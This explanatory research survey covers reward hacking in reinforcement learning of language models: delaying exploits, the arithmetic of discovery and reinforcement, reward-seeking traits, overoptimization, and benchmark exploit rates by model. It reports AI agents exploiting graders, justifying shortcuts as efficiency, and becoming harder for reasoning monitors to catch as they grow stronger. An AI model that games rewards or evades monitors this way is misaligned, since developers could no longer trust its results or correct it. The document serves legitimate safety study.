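The best case for the developer's bet is that an exploit only has to take longer to find than the developer needs to finish training, or to notice the flaw and fix it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) takes the compatible view that reward hacking depends partly on how training unfolds, and not only on how well the designers specified the reward.

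Deng and colleagues showed that a developer can delay reward hacking without closing any loopholes. They built a training simulator and used it to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Until then, the models also produced correct, honest programs slightly more often (a relative gain of 4.7%). Stopping training when hacking became dominant would therefore have given a developer longer runs and somewhat better models. The experiments used small models and loopholes that the researchers already knew how to detect, so the results provide little evidence about hidden exploits.

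Making the exploit more complicated can also delay a model in learning it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a model on maths problems that came with a hint giving away the answer. In some versions the model had to work the hint out, for example by computing 3 × 3 + 3 instead of reading 12. This slowed learning considerably, but the model eventually earned close to the full reward with every version of the hint.

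The extra work also made the cheating easier to see. A second model that read the first one's reasoning could tell when the first used the complicated hints, but not when it used the direct ones. This is probably the strongest reason to make exploits harder even when a learner will find them eventually. If an exploit takes many steps, a monitor has more chances to notice it before it becomes a habit.

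The better problem orders roughly doubled the time before hacking took over, but there is no obvious way to repeat that gain, whereas a cryptographer can strengthen a cipher as much as necessary by lengthening the key. Deng and colleagues also found that allowing more attempts per problem can make hacking take over sooner, so a developer who scales up training could lose some of the time gained.

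Delay helps only while repairs keep up, and at Anthropic they fell behind. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false alarms, which left flawed ones in training longer.

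Thaman expects protective measures to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep adapting them, because more capable models may find subtler exploits. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A delay that is long enough for developers with one generation of models may therefore be too short with the next.

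## What happens to reward exploits as optimization grows stronger

How long a reward exploit stays unused depends on how often the learner stumbles on it and how fast training then reinforces it. More optimization power changes both. More computing time lets the learner make more attempts, and greater skill reduces the number it needs.

### Finding an exploit

Suppose each attempt has the same small probability p of hitting a particular exploit, whatever happened in earlier attempts. A learner that makes N attempts then finds the exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small. If p is one in a million, this gives:

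| Attempts | Chance of finding the exploit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

An exploit that almost never turns up in a short training run will probably turn up in one that is a hundred times longer. The probability of finding it depends only on pN, the chance per attempt times the number of attempts, so making a learner ten times more likely to hit the exploit on each attempt has about the same effect as giving it ten times as many attempts. Having more exploits also raises the probability of finding one. If a task has 100 exploits, each with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, a learner has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them in only 10,000 attempts.

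Testing can't easily rule such exploits out. A developer who wants to keep the chance of discovery below 1% over N training attempts needs p to be below 0.01/N. To be 95% sure of that, the developer needs about 300N test attempts without a hit. For runs of about 59,000 attempts, like those of Deng and colleagues, that is roughly 18 million tests.

This arithmetic assumes that p stays the same, but training can change p before the learner finds the exploit. One possibility is that p falls. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes models trained on games in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When the models saw switching succeed often enough, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When switching was rare, training cut the original model's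 small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. An exploit that a model seldom tries could fade in the same way, as long as honest work keeps earning reward.

Training can also raise p. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which rewards are so hard to hit that learning slows down exponentially. A task that varies from episode to episode is generally easier, even though there is more to learn. The learner's errors grow for a while, which makes its behaviour more varied, so it hits the reward more often.

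We can also learn little from p about an exploit that a learner can reach in small steps that each raise the score a little, as in the game with 30 choices. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describing how learning through self-play stacks "micro discoveries" on top of one another millions of times.

### Reinforcing it

Once a learner finds an exploit, training makes it more common. If each update multiplies the odds of using the exploit by e (about 2.7), they rise from one in a million to even in about 14 updates, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. On this assumption, rarity offers almost no protection once the learner has found the exploit, since one that starts out a thousand times rarer needs only about 7 more updates.

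A constant factor is too generous to rare behaviours, though. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes inspiration from population genetics to predict what happens under GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares their scores. A behaviour's weight θ, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with each batch by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage (how far those attempts score above the rest of their group) and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A gain of 1 means that one update multiplies the behaviour's odds by e. Under this formula, a behaviour that appears in one attempt in a million gains only about a millionth of what it would gain if it appeared in every attempt with the same advantage.

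| Starting share of attempts | Updates to even odds, if each multiplies the odds by e | Batches to even odds under the formula, if κηĀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | about 1,000,000 |

Under the formula, a developer would notice nothing for most of that time. An exploit that starts at one in a million takes half of the million batches to double, and its rise from 1% to 50% takes only the last hundred or so batches.

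In practice, a rare success produces a larger update than the last column reflects. GRPO usually measures advantage in standard deviations, so a single success has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, in a group of 8 attempts and about 7.9 in a group of 64. Learning an exploit on one problem can also make similar exploits more likely on others. A real exploit probably becomes common at a speed between those shown in the two columns.

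Beam's developers fitted κη on one training run and reused it in others. They could then predict which habits would grow during reinforcement learning from how the model behaved beforehand, and they suppressed some of them, such as unnecessary formatting, with filters and changes to the reward. This method works only for habits common enough to count in advance, so it wouldn't help with a one-in-a-million exploit that nobody has seen.

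### Traits that spread with reward

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. A trait can be much broader than a single exploit. In the arithmetic above, the trait is use of the exploit, and the pressure is the extra reward the exploit earns.

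A trait can spread even if it earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a simulated example, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it tended to accompany high-scoring actions, and less common when it accompanied low-scoring ones. Training could not change the trait if no action displayed it. So a habit such as looking through every available file might spread because it helps with honest tasks, and then make the model more likely to come across an exploit.

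Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader rewards and then doing that. The Beam formula gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which is used in one attempt in 100 at first, and reward-seeking is used in only one in a million at first but works everywhere. With κηĀ = 1, each trick needs about 100 batches from its own environment, while reward-seeking needs about a million batches from any environment.

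With ten environments, the tricks take over after about 1,000 batches in total, long before reward-seeking becomes noticeable. With 100,000 environments, the tricks would need about 10 million batches, so reward-seeking would take over first. The two would take equally long with about 10,000 environments, or ten times as many environments if reward-seeking started out ten times rarer. This assumes that what a model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over fully to the others, which is unlikely to be quite true.

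The blog post *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a different toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out very unlikely, it can come to dominate if training is varied enough. When the initial likelihood of reward-seeking and the variety in training are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is close to a straight line.

A reward-seeking model will do honest work wherever that is the best way to score, so reward-seeking isn't itself an exploit. But such a model will also use any exploit it can find, even in environments where it has never hit on one by chance. Adding training environments is a standard way to make a model more capable, so this behavior would be an unwelcome side effect of ordinary progress.

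### Sudden drops and gradual declines

The idea that stronger learners exploit flawed rewards more severely predates today's language-model agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents in simulated settings such as traffic control and blood glucose management. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a qualitatively different behaviour.

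A developer who tests only weaker agents may see nothing wrong before such a drop. The slow start and sudden rise in the Beam formula could produce a similar pattern within a single run, but Pan and colleagues also found thresholds among separately trained agents of different sizes. A larger agent can sometimes carry out a strategy that a smaller one cannot, however long the smaller one trains.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) found a smoother pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

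They measured how far optimization had moved the policy from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the starting policy has a gold score of zero, the scores closely fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest: R(d) = d(α − βd)
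- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and differ between the two methods. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Larger proxy models trained on more data were less prone to over-optimization. Of the two policies Gao and colleagues tested, the larger gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more.

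Best-of-n sampling increases d very slowly as n grows. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for n = 1,000 and only 3.6 for n = 1,000,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at around 1,400 samples, and the whole gain would be lost only at about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling is therefore a weak way to over-optimize a proxy. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

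The two papers describe different kinds of failure. A reward model that is slightly wrong about many answers causes a gradual decline that a developer can measure and extrapolate, while a loophole has no effect until the learner finds it. Later work suggests that harm is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues found a decline from an earlier peak in only about a fifth of their small environments. Dharna and colleagues argue from case studies that foundation models, which learn from internet-scale data before any reinforcement learning, have not removed these failures and can make them worse.

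### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers can now measure exploit rates directly by giving agents tasks with known loopholes. The broadest comparison of models is Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, from May 2026. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as processing data and analysing logs, that all had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts. The system prompt did not mention evaluation or oversight. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks, and a program searched the logs for exploits using fixed rules. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

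| Model | Success on tasks | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3's later training consisted mainly of imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Both models faced the same tasks and loopholes, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families. Because all of their post-training differs, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement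 learning, but it does rule out that these exploits are simply hard to find.

Other companies' models fit the same pattern more loosely. Among OpenAI's, the rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, whose training relied much more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. These models also differ in many other ways, including capability.

Even the two Claude models, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated occasionally on the harder versions, though too rarely for either model's increase to be conclusive by itself. Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two tasks but jumped at five, the first length at which an agent must produce something it can't check itself.

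Thaman's protective measures cut exploits by 87.7% overall. Stricter boundaries around the grader reduced them by 41.5% when used alone, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. But the agents didn't train in the protected environment. An agent that did would have many thousands of attempts to find any remaining loopholes, so the reduction might not last. The newest model tested came out in November 2025, and the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

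*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also from May 2026, tests more directly whether hiding an exploit helps. In one experiment, the researchers stored the answers to Wordle games in a file system at six levels of concealment, from the lowest, where the instructions gave the answer's location, to the highest, where the answer was encrypted and buried among decoys. Over 30 runs per model at each level, exploit rates fell steadily as the answer became harder to find. This suggests that difficulty protects a reward to some extent. But the models weren't being trained on the game, so a success in one run didn't make the exploit more likely in the next.

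Training makes the protection much weaker. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a model with 7 billion parameters came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps when maths problems included a direct hint. Hints that took up to three calculations to decode only delayed this. Three calculations is a low barrier, and every problem had a hint, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to really obscure exploits. In a separate experiment, though, a smaller model learned to use hints that appeared in only about a quarter of the training data.

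The same researchers trained several models to exploit loopholes and used a separate language model as a monitor to detect this from the models' written reasoning. Stronger models were harder to catch because their reasoning looked more convincing. Enlarging the monitor from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters helped only slightly. Developers who rely on noticing an exploit in time to repair the reward may therefore find this harder with each new model.

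### Ability and inclination

A model may exploit only 1% of tasks because it can't find exploits in the rest, or because it finds an exploit in every task but uses only one in a hundred. Hardness explains the low rate only in the first case.

In the Wordle experiment, two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5, used the answer every time the instructions told them where it was, and never at any other level of concealment. They were evidently willing to use it, and at the next level they could have found it by listing the contents of the folder they were already in, which any coding agent can do. The game was protected because these models didn't look around, and a little training could change that.

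Across all of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a model's skill at the games is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of the games in which it didn't cheat, the highest share of the 12 models tested, and used an exploit in 9.5% of its runs. The weakest player, Gemma 4 31B, won 39.6% and used an exploit in 9.0%. Rates also varied with the kind of loophole, so a low rate on one kind is weak evidence of a low rate on another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in the game's code in 28% of runs.

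Models also differ widely in how often they exploit the same kind of loophole. Grok 4.1 Fast read a hidden solution in 56.3% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 1.8%, although Claude was the better player in those games when it didn't cheat.

In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of the tasks, but on the standard versions o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs and Opus in none. Opus occasionally used exploits on the harder versions, which had the same loopholes, so it probably didn't cheat less just because the exploits were too hard for it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero completed fewer tasks than either model and cheated the most.

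Instructions can change a model's inclinations without changing its abilities. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to follow the rules lowered exploit rates, and explicitly forbidding exploits lowered them further, but not to zero. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect overall, though Claude and Gemini cheated less when threatened. Each combination of model, game and type of instruction had only ten runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

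More optimization might make a model more willing to use an exploit as well as better at finding one. The gap between the two DeepSeek models could mean that R1-Zero was more willing to cheat, better at finding exploits, or both, and Thaman's benchmark can't separate these explanations. Models whose reasoning was visible explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often by treating the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. Training that rewards quick solutions could strengthen that tendency.

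Unlike hardness, a model's good inclinations don't automatically weaken as the model gets better at searching. But they are less reliable during training on a flawed reward. A cheating rate of 0.6%, like DeepSeek-V3's, is low for a finished product. A model that cheated at that rate while training on an exploitable reward would produce an average of six exploits per 1,000 attempts, and training would reinforce each one that outscored honest work.
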